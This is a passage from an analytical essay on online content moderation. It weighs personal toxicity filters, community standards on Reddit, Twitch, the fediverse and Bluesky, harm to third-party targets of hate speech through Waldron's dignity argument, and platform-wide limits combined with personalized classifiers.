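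Most of the sensitivities in these studies were to subjects such as food or needles, where a post can make its point without the upsetting detail. Hostility is harder to remove because it is often the point of the post. When Heung and colleagues showed disabled participants an ableist comment that AI had reworded to be milder, most disliked it. They called it fake and patronising, and one called it "diet ableism". The rewording did not change what the commenter meant, and everyone else could still read the original.

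Rewriting a post also attributes to its author something she never said, whereas hiding it loses her a reader. Suppose Ana writes that the town council is "run by thieves", and Ben's filter shows him, under her name, "I'm unhappy with how the council spends money". Ben may reply to the mild version and leave Ana puzzled, or tell a neighbour that she has no serious complaint. Ben can see from the badge that the software has changed her words, but Ana is not notified.

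Rashed and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that some writers might be glad to reach people who would otherwise have avoided their posts, while others might feel that the software had distorted their voice. The least-restriction argument doesn't settle the matter, because it is based on how many people can read a text, and that comparison holds only if they all read the same one.

Ana would have less to object to if the software described her message in the third person: "Ana accuses the council of theft." Ben would learn what she meant without reading her exact words, and he wouldn't mistake the software's words for hers. One of Heung and colleagues' participants suggested a similar arrangement for ableist comments, with a content warning first, then the type of ableism, then a labelled paraphrase, and finally a button to show the original.

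## Standards set by communities

People who build their own filters do all the work themselves and can't tell which comments others in the conversation have seen. A group can address both problems by setting one standard for its own space. Anyone who dislikes the standard can, in principle, go elsewhere.

### Four systems

Reddit consists of subreddits, which are forums on particular topics. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, explains that volunteer moderators set and enforce each subreddit's rules, while Reddit's paid staff enforce the rules for the whole site. Moderators have long automated part of this work with Automod, a program that looks for words and patterns they specify.

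In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub. According to Android Authority (2026), it uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule, and moderators decide whether the software removes suspected violations or sends them for review. Loupia (2026), in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs à mieux faire*, reports that Reddit opened it to all new communities after testing it in more than 700, with a wider release to follow. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub will eventually take over Automod's enforcement work, along with two other tools.

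Since 2024, subreddits have also been able to turn on a harassment filter with a low and a high setting. The filter uses a language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's own staff and tools had removed, according to Reddit's support page as quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment*. Rules Hub lets a subreddit write its own definition, while this filter lets it choose how strictly to apply one shared across the site.

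On Twitch, each streamer sets the standard for the chat in their own channel. A tool called AutoMod holds suspicious messages until a moderator allows or rejects them. Twitch's developer documentation lists five preset levels, from 0 (no filtering) to 4, and eight categories that a streamer can adjust separately. A streamer might not expect that moving from level 3 to level 4 changes swearing from unfiltered to filtered as strictly as racism.

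The strictness levels in Twitch's AutoMod make less difference than they appear to. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent test messages to private channels. AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages at its strictest level, and raising the level above 1 improved its performance by just 1.1%. It seems to detect mainly slurs. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments it had missed, it caught all of them. Even at level 2, it also blocked 89.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive words in a friendly or educational way, which Twitch's guidelines allow.

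Both results come from difficult material. Three of the four collections of hateful text focused on subtle hate or on examples written to fool classifiers, and the researchers built the harmless sentences around 20 phrases chosen for being sensitive. But AutoMod did no better on real comments that every annotator had found hateful, catching 19%. A channel for gay gamers therefore can't use the levels to allow its members' own slang while blocking politely worded contempt. According to Twitch's guide for streamers, a channel can list words that AutoMod should let through, but that would also let through attacks that use the same words.

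The fediverse is a network of independent servers that exchange messages, and Mastodon is its most popular software. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) explain in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* that each server's administrators make their own rules but can punish only their own users. If someone on another server insults their members, the administrators can filter that server's messages, block it entirely, or try to persuade its administrators to act.

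Bluesky separates labelling a post from hiding it. Anyone can run a service that labels posts, and users subscribe to the services they want and choose what each label does, such as hiding the post, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). About 60 services were running when the study appeared, and one of the five busiest community services catered to Japanese players of Final Fantasy 14. Bluesky's own service uses labels such as "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", and it applied about 10.7 million labels to posts in 2025, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) notes that researchers previously had trouble obtaining moderation decisions. Bluesky's labels are public, so outsiders can examine them.

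Bluesky's labeling services only partly fit the idea of a community standard. Subscribers to the same service receive the same labels but can choose how to handle them, so two subscribers may not see the same conversation.

### How far norms differ

There is little reason to let each community write its own rules unless communities want different ones. The best-known evidence on whether they do is a 2018 study of Reddit by Chandrasekharan and co-authors, which distinguished macro norms shared by most of the site, meso norms shared by groups of subreddits, and micro norms specific to a single subreddit.

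To find the macro norms described in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) gathered more than two million comments that moderators of 100 subreddits had removed. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to tell its removed comments from those left up. Then they ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict whether the other subreddits would also have removed it. If at least 85 classifiers predicted removal, they counted the comment as breaking a norm that holds across Reddit.

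Sorting these comments by topic gave eight norms. Several match ordinary ideas of toxicity, such as those against racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. One forbids abusing or criticising moderators, and may reflect the views of moderators more than those of their communities. Another forbids "opposing political views around Donald Trump". What counts as opposing depends on the subreddit, so a forum of supporters and a forum of critics could both follow this norm while each removes what the other allows.

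The method may make subreddits look more alike than they are. The classifiers were trained on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, although most comments on Reddit survive, so they probably predict removal too often. If many of them detect little more than slurs, they would also agree with one another more than the moderators do.

Communities' rules can differ more than their views of what is offensive. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) covers violations ranging from formatting mistakes to trolling, and two subreddits that disagree about formatting may have the same view of insults. Looking only at shared norms cannot measure how much communities' standards overlap either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) counts violations of the eight macro norms and acknowledges that this leaves out comments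 that break only a local rule.

Newer work tries to recover the unwritten criteria that moderators apply. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) does this for 97 subreddits and compares the results with those of ChatGPT, which in one version is given the subreddit's official rules along with the comment. All but two of the subreddits supplied at least 10,000 training examples, which few communities could match. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert found removed comments in 41,097 subreddits, but only 100 of them had the 5,000 removals in ten months that they required to train a classifier.

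A small forum must therefore rely on written rules and a general-purpose model, as in Rules Hub. This may work better for the forum's local rules than for its standard of toxicity, given the language model's uneven results in *The Gray Area*.

### The freedom to leave

Defenders of community standards can answer many complaints by pointing out that people can leave. Nobody has to read a forum devoted to crude jokes, and anyone who finds a forum too strict can start another. The strength of this answer depends on who is complaining.

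If all the members of a town forum agree that it is fine to mock a refugee family living nearby, their agreement can't justify the posts to the family, who had no say in it. Being free to leave the forum doesn't protect the family either, because they never joined it and the members don't want to leave. Any intervention has to come from outside the community, for example from the company that runs the platform. Reddit has banned subreddits that kept breaking its site-wide rules, and it can also quarantine them, which makes them harder to reach.

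A minority inside a community can leave, but leaving has drawbacks. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers* describes a case from October 2026 that didn't involve toxicity. The moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit about freely shared software, banned projects built with AI, required projects to have several contributors, and told people who don't speak English to find another community. One developer objected that the rules could exclude a nine-year-old project because it had only one contributor. Another user started a rival subreddit, r/TrueOpenSource, and the moderators acknowledged it as a possible refuge.

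So the dissenters could go elsewhere, but the original subreddit kept its name, its archive and probably most of its readers. The first people to join a new forum find it almost empty, so a minority has to leave together for the move to be worthwhile. Members lose the most by leaving when a community has no substitute. A gay mother on the only forum for her child's rare disease can escape its jokes about gay people only by giving up the medical advice, so a personal filter would serve her better than the right to leave.

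Belonging to two communities with conflicting rules raises a different problem. Dana belongs to a support group whose members call themselves by a reclaimed slur, and to a sports forum that bans the word. She can follow each group's rule as long as the two spaces stay separate, but software often mixes them. Reddit's home feed shows posts from very different communities together, so readers see a post without the context that explains it. On Bluesky, Dana might subscribe to one labelling service from each group. If the sports fans' service labels a post that the support group's service leaves alone, the app follows the stricter service unless she tells it to ignore that label. On the fediverse, she might need two accounts because one server blocks the other. Leaving either group would mean losing something she values, and it wouldn't settle which rule should govern a shared feed.

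The hardest disputes are over who counts as a member. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2023) likens the company's system to a democracy in which everyone can vote, though the votes raise or lower posts and moderators create each subreddit's rules. The votes may also come from outside the community. According to Search Engine Journal's *At Mod World, Reddit’s CEO Just Gave Brands More Reasons To Build*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained that people vote on posts in the home feed without understanding the subreddit they came from. He suggested separating following a subreddit from joining it, so that newcomers would watch first and earn the ability to comment later.

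Any claim about what a community wants depends on who counts as a member, just as a jury's verdict on a comment depends on who is on the jury. Leaving can't resolve a dispute about who may stay, and it can distort measures of what the community wants. If 300 of a forum's 1,000 members oppose a rule and 250 of them leave or get banned, support for the rule rises from 70% to 93% even though nobody has changed their mind.

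### When one community blocks another

On the fediverse, communities can punish each other by blocking servers, without a company in charge. Colglazier and colleagues studied 214 server blocks from 2021 and 2022. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, all of which had replied to someone on the other server before the block. They compared each with a similar account that had not been through a block, from 91 days before the block to 91 days after.

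The median account on a blocked server made 18.5 posts in the week before the block and 13 in the week after, while the median for matched accounts stayed at 20.5. Activity on the blocking servers fell no more than among matched accounts. The researchers also scored the posts with Perspective and found no detectable change in toxicity on the blocked or blocking servers.

The blocks in the study probably did little harm to members of the blocking servers. But administrators choose whom to block, and they may avoid blocking servers where their members have many friends, so other blocks could do more harm. The drop in activity on blocked servers does not prove that people there stopped posting, because some may have opened accounts elsewhere. Colglazier and colleagues leave that possibility for future research.

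Blocking another server still protects the blocking server's members even if the blocked users don't become any politer, because the members stop receiving their posts. It doesn't protect the members from what the blocked users tell everyone else about them.

A block also affects users who did nothing wrong. Mastodon deletes the follower links between the two servers, so a user can lose her contacts on the other server because of what others on her own server wrote or what her administrator tolerated. Colglazier and colleagues note that she can move to another server "at least in theory" and take her data and social ties with her. But she may not hear about the block unless an administrator announces it, and some of those ties may already be gone by the time she does.

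### Shared work and individual fit

A community standard takes much less work than having each viewer choose their own settings. When AutoMod holds a threatening message for review, one moderator reads it so the rest of the channel doesn't have to. A group can keep one list of ableist phrases up to date so that each disabled user doesn't have to maintain their own. Members also know what the others are likely to have seen, and newcomers can read the rules before they post.

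In return, each member gives up some control, and how much depends on who has joined. Suppose two forums have 100 members each, and half of the 200 people want to hide a certain kind of joke. The table shows how many people get what they want.

| Members who want the jokes hidden | One rule for both forums | Majority rule in each forum | Perfect personal filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in one forum, 20 in the other | 100 | 160 | 200 |
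| 50 in each | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Community standards improve on a platform-wide standard only if people with similar tolerances gather in the same communities. Because people choose their forums, grouping them by forum may match their tolerances better than grouping them by age or race. But many people join a forum for its subject rather than for how its members behave, and the AOL users in Barnoy's survey disagreed about what to remove even though they used the same news site.

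A platform can offer both community and personal settings. Twitch lets viewers add their own chat filters, which Shukla and colleagues found to behave just like AutoMod at its strictest level. Viewers can use these filters to make a lenient channel stricter for themselves, but they can't recover messages that the streamer's settings have held back. A community that wants to suit more of its members could therefore keep its common rule lenient and let them filter further, though those who did so would no longer be reading the same conversation as the rest.

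## When the person attacked is not the viewer

A lenient common rule and stricter personal filters can give all of a forum's members what they want to read, but they don't help the outsiders whom members write about, such as the refugee family mocked on the town forum.

### What a viewer's consent covers

A person's consent removes only her own complaint. A boxer who agrees to let her opponent hit her doesn't give the opponent permission to hit the referee. Similarly, a viewer who sets a permissive threshold gives up her own complaint about the texts it lets through, but she has no authority to give up the complaint of a third-party target whom one of those texts harms. Her choice of threshold therefore can't settle whether the platform should show her that text.

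Discussions of free speech can overlook the person attacked. Eurozine's *The harm of hate speech* criticises the historian Timothy Garton Ash for defending open expression while saying almost nothing about what hate speech may do to its targets.

The objection doesn't prove that the platform should remove the text. A scathing review may drive away half a restaurant's customers, but few people think readers need the owner's permission to see it. Someone who wants a post removed must still show that it harms the target, that the target has a claim against that kind of harm, and that the harm is serious or likely enough to justify silencing the speaker. The objection is also compatible with the case for viewer choice, which covered only texts whose sole fault is that they offend some of their readers, so the dispute is about how many such texts there are.

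A text can harm the person it attacks even if she never reads it or hears about it. It won't offend her, but it could persuade an employer to reject her. Even ratings by members of the targeted group don't measure this second kind of harm, because they show how a text strikes people who have read it.

### Five ways a post can harm its target

Suppose Leila, a Muslim pharmacist, runs a shop in a small town, and people on a local forum are writing about her.

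Some of them send her insults. Leila is then both target and viewer, so her own filter can hide the insults from her. But it can also hide a threat she needs to know about, which is why Jigsaw said Tune wasn't meant for direct targets of harassment.

A second post claims that Muslim pharmacists tamper with other people's medicine. Some of Leila's customers believe it and go elsewhere, and her landlord decides not to renew her lease. This can happen even if Leila never sees the post. Other people's filters help her if they hide the post from readers it would have convinced. People who seek out attacks on Muslims probably believe them already, so those readers may be people who are still undecided. If undecided people use filters, filters could considerably reduce this harm.

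A third post urges readers to gather outside the shop on Saturday. Hiding it from people who would never have gone makes no difference to Leila, and the people who would go have no reason to filter out the invitation.

If a post gives a woman's home address, one hostile reader is enough to put her in danger, and any reader can copy the address to another site. A toxicity filter might miss the post, because "She lives at 14 Mill Lane" isn't rude. Sexualised images of real people raise a similar problem, since the person who wants to see the image isn't the person it shows.

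Finally, posts saying that Muslims don't belong in the town become an ordinary part of the forum. Perhaps no reader does anything because of them, but Leila can no longer count on strangers to treat her as an equal. Whether this is a harm in its own right is much disputed.

| Harm | Must Leila read the post? | Her own filter | Other people's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct abuse | Yes | Hides it, along with any warning it contains | No effect |
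| Changed attitudes | No | No effect | Help if persuadable readers use them |
| Incitement or coordination | No | May hide a warning | Help only if would-be attackers use them |
| Exposure of private facts | No | May hide a warning | Little effect, since one reader is enough |
| Loss of public standing | Disputed | May leave her falsely confident | Little effect while the posts stay public |

### Who stops reading

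A platform might judge its filters by how many views of toxic posts they prevent. That measure can greatly overstate how much the filters protect the person attacked.

Suppose the post about gathering outside the shop has 10,000 possible readers, and 6,000 of them use filters that hide it. If they saw the post, one in 1,000 of these 6,000 would act against Leila, compared with one in 100 of the other 4,000. Without filters, the expected number of people who act is 6 + 40 = 46. With filters, it is 40. The filters reduce views by 60%, but they reduce the number of people expected to act by only 13%.

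More generally, let f be the share of possible readers who filter the post out, and suppose the remaining readers are k times as likely to act. Filters then reduce the expected number of actors by

f / [f + (1 − f) × k].

| How much likelier the remaining readers are to act | Fall in views | Fall in expected actors |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times | 60% | 13% |
| 100 times | 60% | 1.5% |

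These numbers are invented, and nobody knows k for a real post. It is probably above 1 for a call to harass someone, because people who dislike such posts are more likely to filter them and less likely to join in. The calculation also treats each reader's decision as independent. If people join only when they expect a crowd, losing six of them could have a larger effect than the calculated 13%.

Filters can also hide the post from people who would have helped. Suppose one in 200 of the people who filter it out would have reported it or warned Leila, compared with one in 2,000 of the others. Filtering would cut the expected number of helpers from 32 to 2. Leila might be worse off than if nobody had used a filter.

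### Waldron's argument from assurance

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives an influential account of the fifth harm, loss of public standing, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He developed it in his 2009 lectures, *Dignity and Defamation*, to defend hate speech laws, which most democracies outside the United States have. A platform deciding whether to delete a post faces the same question of what the post does to its target.

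Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a person's standing as a full member of society, with the same basic claim to justice as anyone else. Having that standing in law is of limited use to people who can't rely on it. In a well-ordered society, people can leave home without wondering whether a shop will turn them away or a stranger will humiliate them. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance."

Waldron compares assurance to street lighting, which is available to everyone and benefits each person. But no utility company can supply assurance, because it depends on millions of citizens treating one another as equals as a matter of course, so that nobody needs to put up a sign welcoming Muslims. For the same reason, a few hostile signs can do disproportionate damage. Waldron cites a historian of the Ku Klux Klan who found people still speaking in subdued voices about a cross burned nearby years before.

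Hateful publications also give other bigots a rival assurance, that they have company. Waldron quotes the leader of a Nazi group that wanted to march through Skokie, Illinois, who hoped to get local anti-Semites to "come out of the woodwork and stand up for themselves". When critics warn that bans drive hatred underground, Waldron replies that this is the purpose of the bans. He wants bigots to seem isolated and to find it harder to contact one another.

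Waldron thinks the immediate aim of hate-speech laws is to keep visible hatred from undermining people's standing, not to protect them from offence. In his view, the law may protect Muslims from the published claim that they are all terrorists, but it shouldn't protect them from attacks on the Koran, however distressing they find those attacks. He declines to argue that hate-speech laws reduce violence or discrimination.

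If Waldron is right, personal filters do little about this harm. One of his examples is the "Christians only" signs that Jews once faced in the United States. A hotel could have kept its sign up and offered passers-by glasses that hid it. People who disliked the sign would have had a more pleasant walk, but everyone else could still have read it. A Jewish traveller wearing the glasses would have felt welcome until the hotel refused her a room. Leila's filter could mislead her in the same way.

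### Objections to Waldron

Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, agrees that assurance matters but argues that Waldron has misidentified the threat to it. If Leila can't count on fair treatment, that is ultimately because some of her neighbours despise Muslims and would act on it. A hateful post reveals their contempt, but removing the post leaves the contempt in place, and she may learn of it in subtler ways. Simpson also doubts that isolated bigots can lower a group's status when law and ordinary social practice affirm it.

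Waldron's idea of a rival assurance is a partial answer. Ten people who each despise Leila in private may do nothing, but a post can show them that others share their contempt. Publication then has an effect that their private contempt did not. This is a claim about how posts affect readers, and Simpson asks for evidence of such effects. He compares the common view of hate speech to pollution, where many acts that harm no identifiable person can together degrade an environment everyone depends on. He allows that hate speech might work this way, but it might instead be a by-product of social hierarchies that does little to sustain them.

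The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker defended hate speech as a way for speakers to disclose their values. He also argued that its harm occurs through the minds of those who hear it, according to a review of Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A defender of viewer choice could use this second point to argue that if an adult chooses to read a post and then mistreats Leila, he is the one who wrongs her. Waldron replies that all speech has its effects by being understood, so the listener's part in the harm can't show that the speech is harmless. More than one person can also be to blame. If a man attacks Leila at home, he is responsible for the attack, and so, to a lesser degree, is the person who told him where she lives.

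Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that a democracy may fairly enforce anti-discrimination laws only if opponents of those laws have had the chance to speak against them, however viciously. Weinstein likewise argues that bans on hate speech can undermine such laws, both morally and in the public's eyes. Waldron thinks the strong form of this objection is absurd. He says it would mean that, because Britain bans some racist publications, its police may not arrest people who beat up a Muslim minicab driver.

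Dworkin told Waldron that he meant restrictions on speech create a deficit in legitimacy, which may be only partial. Waldron answers that restrictions also vary in degree. A law might forbid comparing a minority to vermin while letting people oppose anti-discrimination law, or even deny that governments owe everyone equal concern. Waldron thinks such a narrow law would reduce legitimacy only slightly, particularly because he regards basic racial equality as a settled question.

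Waldron acknowledges that calling a question settled is risky, since people in power could use the same label to silence ongoing disagreement. Dworkin's objection is weaker against a platform, because banned users can still publish elsewhere and vote, though it becomes stronger if one company hosts most of a country's political debate.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Waldron can separate dignity from offence. Waldron allows people to ridicule the beliefs of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, but treats the claim that its politicians can't be trusted with public money as group defamation. But ridiculing all of a person's moral beliefs can also lower her standing. Moderators will probably apply this distinction inconsistently if philosophers struggle to draw it.

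The reviewer also suspects that Waldron's best examples are persuasive because demeaning people in public is cruel, which is a simpler explanation than lost assurance. Waldron quotes President Lyndon Johnson's remark that a man has a right not to be insulted in front of his children. In that example, the man and his children hear the insult. To the extent that the harm is humiliation, a filter that keeps the insult from them prevents more of the harm than Waldron's theory implies.

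### An attack its target never learns of

Suppose 200 people join a private group, each clicking through a warning that it contains attacks on Muslims. One of them posts that Leila, a Muslim, is unfit to handle medicine because of her religion. Nobody outside the group sees the post, and Leila never hears of it.

A person who never sees the post attacking her suffers no offence and feels as secure as before. If assurance is only a feeling, she has lost nothing. But Waldron wants people to have confidence they can reasonably hold, and hers may now be mistaken.

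Simpson considers a similar case, in which a woman never notices that the people around her are prejudiced against her, because she is sheltered or lucky. Arguably, someone should tell her so that she can protect herself. If so, her ignorance doesn't make her secure, and her basic problem is the prejudice. By this reasoning, the private group makes Leila's position worse only if the post makes its members more hostile or more ready to act.

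Waldron's argument about public standing applies weakly here, because it concerns the visible environment, and hardly anyone can see the group. But he wants to drive hatred underground partly so that bigots can't coordinate, and a private group lets them coordinate every day, even though it might look like the underground he has in mind. The group's size also matters, because people can know that a group with 250,000 members exists without reading its posts, and Leila couldn't tell which of her customers belonged.

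Suppose one of the 200 is Leila's landlord, and the post persuades him not to renew her lease. She loses her shop and never finds out why. Everyone who saw the post agreed to see it, but Leila is the one harmed. Whether a real platform should worry about this depends on how often such posts change what readers do.

### What happened when Reddit made viewers opt in

Reddit has tested something close to the private group on a much larger scale. When it quarantines a subreddit, visitors must click through a warning to enter, and the subreddit's posts disappear from search results and the feed of popular posts. Reddit wants to keep people from coming across the content by accident and to push the community to police itself.

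*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two quarantined subreddits. r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum for men, was quarantined in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that was known for racist posts, was quarantined in June 2019. The researchers analysed more than 85 million posts and comments from the six months before and the six months after each quarantine. They compared each subreddit with 100 others to allow for trends across Reddit.

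| | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers when quarantined | Over 250,000 | Over 750,000 |
| Change in arrival of new users | −79.5% | −58% |
| Change in activity of existing users | −52.4% | +3.8% (not statistically significant) |
| Change in hateful language measured | Little change in misogyny | Little change in racism |

The barrier kept out many newcomers but did not change how the existing members talked. This roughly matches the example of 10,000 readers, where the filter turns away the people least likely to cause trouble. But a community that recruits fewer people may have fewer members who could act against a target years later. On r/TheRedPill, existing members also became about half as active. If misogynistic words made up the same share of their posts as before, they posted about half as many of those words in total.

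The researchers measured hateful language by counting words from lists, so they could have missed contempt expressed politely. The results also don't show what happened to the women and minorities members wrote about. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) points out that moderation can have good effects inside a community and bad ones elsewhere. After Reddit banned a racist subreddit in 2015, the subreddit's former users more than doubled their posting on r/The_Donald.

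A quarantine is also stronger than an ordinary personal filter. Reddit hid the subreddits from everyone who didn't deliberately open them, whereas a slider changes nothing for people who leave it on a permissive setting. Optional filters would therefore probably reduce the number of newcomers by less than the quarantine did.

### From online posts to offline attacks

The main study of harm to targets is *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021), in which Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz examined whether anti-refugee posts on Facebook contributed to crimes against refugees in Germany. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018), their data covered 3,335 attacks over two years, along with local conditions such as wealth, support for far-right politics and earlier hate crime.

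When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities with high social media use than in otherwise similar ones with low use. This could happen without Facebook causing any attacks, for example if a news story angered people who also used Facebook heavily. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at times when Facebook or local internet access failed for reasons unrelated to refugees. If Facebook was spreading the hostility that led to attacks, the link between online sentiment and attacks should weaken during these failures. In an earlier draft, Müller and Schwarz (2019) reported that the link disappeared. They also found that it was weaker when other news distracted people, and absent for Facebook posts unrelated to refugees.

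These checks make coincidence a less likely explanation, but the study compares places rather than people, so it can't show whether the attackers had read particular posts. An outage blocks hateful posts and also keeps people from organising on Facebook, so the result is evidence about persuasion and coordination together.

The evidence from Facebook outages is even less informative about personal filters, because an outage takes Facebook away from everyone, including the people most likely to attack someone. In the example of 10,000 readers, an outage would reduce the expected number who act because of this post from 46 to zero. A personal filter could leave most of the effect in place if would-be attackers never switch it on. Evidence that online hatred contributes to violence therefore supports the concern about third-party targets, but not the use of personal filters to address it.

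### Whether reading hatred dulls people's reactions

Hateful posts could also change readers gradually. According to the desensitisation hypothesis, which Wiktor Soral and colleagues helped develop, people who often encounter hate speech come to find it less disturbing and grow more prejudiced against its targets. This would broaden the consent objection, because a viewer may accept the risk of becoming more callous, but the people he later deals with have not agreed to it.

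In a brain-imaging experiment in Poland, reported in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* (2023), participants considered stories about people in pain after about 15 minutes of exposure to hate speech. The exposure reduced activity in a region on the right side of the brain that people use when thinking about what others feel or believe. The reduction was similar whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab.

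That result suggests that readers become less attentive to other people's minds in general, more than that they become hostile towards one group. If the effect lasted, it could harm a reader's colleagues and family as well as the group under attack. But a weaker brain response in a scanner doesn't show that someone would refuse a person a lease, and a short experiment can't show what years of reading would do.

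In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people who had seen others attacked were less likely to rate comments as toxic. This fits the hypothesis, but it fits other explanations equally well. For example, people who are less easily offended may spend more time in places where they see attacks.

The wider literature has the same problem. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, found 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. Twenty-five were correlational, 22 were randomised experiments, and eight were experiments without random assignment. Most collected data from individuals, often through self-reports, and only six analysed online posts or their relationship to particular places. The largest experiment had 1,112 participants. If one reader in 1,000 would act against a target, a sample that size would include about one such person on average, so these experiments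 can't reliably detect rare acts, though they can detect changes in average attitudes.

The Nextdoor trials found no change in users' behaviour, which is also evidence against large effects on ordinary readers. The trials measured behaviour on the site, so they don't rule out effects elsewhere, and milder offensive comments may work differently from organised hatred. Still, the results make it harder to assume that every reduction in exposure makes the remaining posts less hostile.

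### When removal hurts the people it should protect

A defender of viewer choice can accept the consent objection and still oppose removal. Removing a post is certain to deprive the speaker of an audience, but for most posts nobody can show that they will harm people who never read them. Removal can also deprive the people under attack of an audience. When Leila quotes the claim about Muslim pharmacists to refute it, her reply contains the same words as the attack, so a classifier may flag this counter-speech (speech that answers or criticises hatred) along with the hatred.

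Suppose a site has 100 hateful posts about Muslims and 10,000 harmless ones. At the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured for Perspective on one dataset, automatic removal would leave up about 75 of the hateful posts and delete about 120 of the harmless ones. Error rates on a real site would differ, but when harmless posts greatly outnumber hateful ones, even a low rate of false alarms can silence many people.

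With personal filters, readers with permissive settings could still see both the attack on Leila and her reply, which is an advantage if some of them are undecided. The outcome is worse when a politely worded attack passes the filter and her angry reply doesn't, because readers with strict settings then see only the accusation.

Hateful posts can also silence minorities. Waldron thinks restricting such posts might produce more speech overall, because people would no longer be afraid to take part, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Restrictions also carry the risk that powerful groups will claim protection meant for vulnerable ones. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that evangelical Christians in the United States could present themselves as an oppressed group and demand limits on criticism of their beliefs.

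This reply is a strong objection to removing a crude generalisation about Muslims, because the harm is hard to trace and a classifier could easily confuse the insult with a discussion of it. It is a much weaker objection to removing Leila's home address or a call to surround her shop on Saturday. A moderator can see from such posts what their readers might do, and very little counter-speech needs to repeat the address.

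## Limits that no user setting can lift

A platform can hide a person's home address from everyone and still let each reader choose whether to see crude jokes. This design combines a fixed limit, which applies regardless of a user's choices, with a personal setting for all other content.

### Combining a limit with a personal setting

The platform needs a limit classifier, software that judges whether a text breaks the fixed limit and reports how confident it is. Let b(x) be 1 if the classifier judges that text x breaks the limit and 0 if not. Let c(x) be its confidence, from 0 to 100, and τ the confidence the platform requires before it acts. Let h(v, x) be 1 if viewer v's own setting would hide x. The combined rule is:

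hide x from v if b(x) = 1 and c(x) ≥ τ; otherwise, hide x from v only if h(v, x) = 1.

The table shows the outcomes when τ is 90.

| Limit classifier's judgement | Viewer's setting would show x | Viewer's setting would hide x |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the limit, confidence 97 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Breaks the limit, confidence 80 | Shown | Hidden |
| Within the limit | Shown | Hidden |

The limit overrides the viewer only in the top left cell, where it hides a text she was willing to read. It can't restore a text that her own filter hid by mistake, such as Leila's angry reply to the claim about Muslim pharmacists. Lowering τ moves texts from the second row to the first, so the platform makes more of the decisions.

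The limit applies to every viewer, so it hides a text that breaks it from everyone. It can therefore protect a third-party target when personal filters don't. For example, it hides the post about gathering outside Leila's shop even from people who left their filters off. The speaker has the same claim to notice, reasons and an appeal as under any platform-wide standard.

### How personalized models handle clear hatred

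In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this design on the ratings Kumar and colleagues had collected. They trained one model to predict each comment's majority label and another with a separate output for each of 2,883 annotators. They then singled out 155 unusually lenient annotators, who had answered "not at all toxic" on more than half of the comments they rated when the most common verdict was toxic.

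To test how the models handled unmistakable hatred, the researchers used *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It contains 2,563 short hateful sentences, including threats to shoot members of a group, and 1,165 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it.

| | Majority model | Personalized model, all annotators | Personalized model, 155 lenient annotators | Limit classifier alone |
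|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on annotators' own labels | 0.690 | 0.746 | 0.673 | 0.579 |
| Hateful HateCheck sentences caught | 94.1% | 84.2% | 41.8% | 99.6% |

The personalized model matched people's own labels better than the majority model did. Lenient annotators gained the most, since the majority model had scored only 0.544 for them. But the filters personalized for them would have let through more than half of the hateful sentences. The personalized model also missed some threats, while the majority model caught them all.

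The contrast between 94.1% and 41.8% makes the majority model look better than it was. Its overall macro F1 on HateCheck was only 0.613, which implies that it also flagged about 72% of the harmless sentences. One reason may be that Moscato and colleagues counted any rating above zero as toxic, so the model learned to flag comments that people had found only slightly rude. They defend this cutoff by arguing that anyone who finds a text hateful should also find it at least slightly toxic. That is reasonable, but people can find a text slightly toxic without finding it hateful, and someone who tolerates mild rudeness doesn't necessarily tolerate threats.

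The 155 lenient annotators never saw the HateCheck sentences. The 41.8% is the model's prediction of how they would have reacted, based on their ratings of other comments. The model had as few as 12 ratings to learn from for a lenient annotator, but at least 35 for each of the others. For 62% of the lenient group, it predicted "not toxic" for every comment in the survey's test set. Some of these people may tolerate nearly anything, and others may have clicked the same answer 20 times to finish a paid task. The study therefore shows that a personalized classifier can let threats of violence through, but gives a poor estimate of how often this would happen for users who really are tolerant.

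### Who gained and who lost from the override

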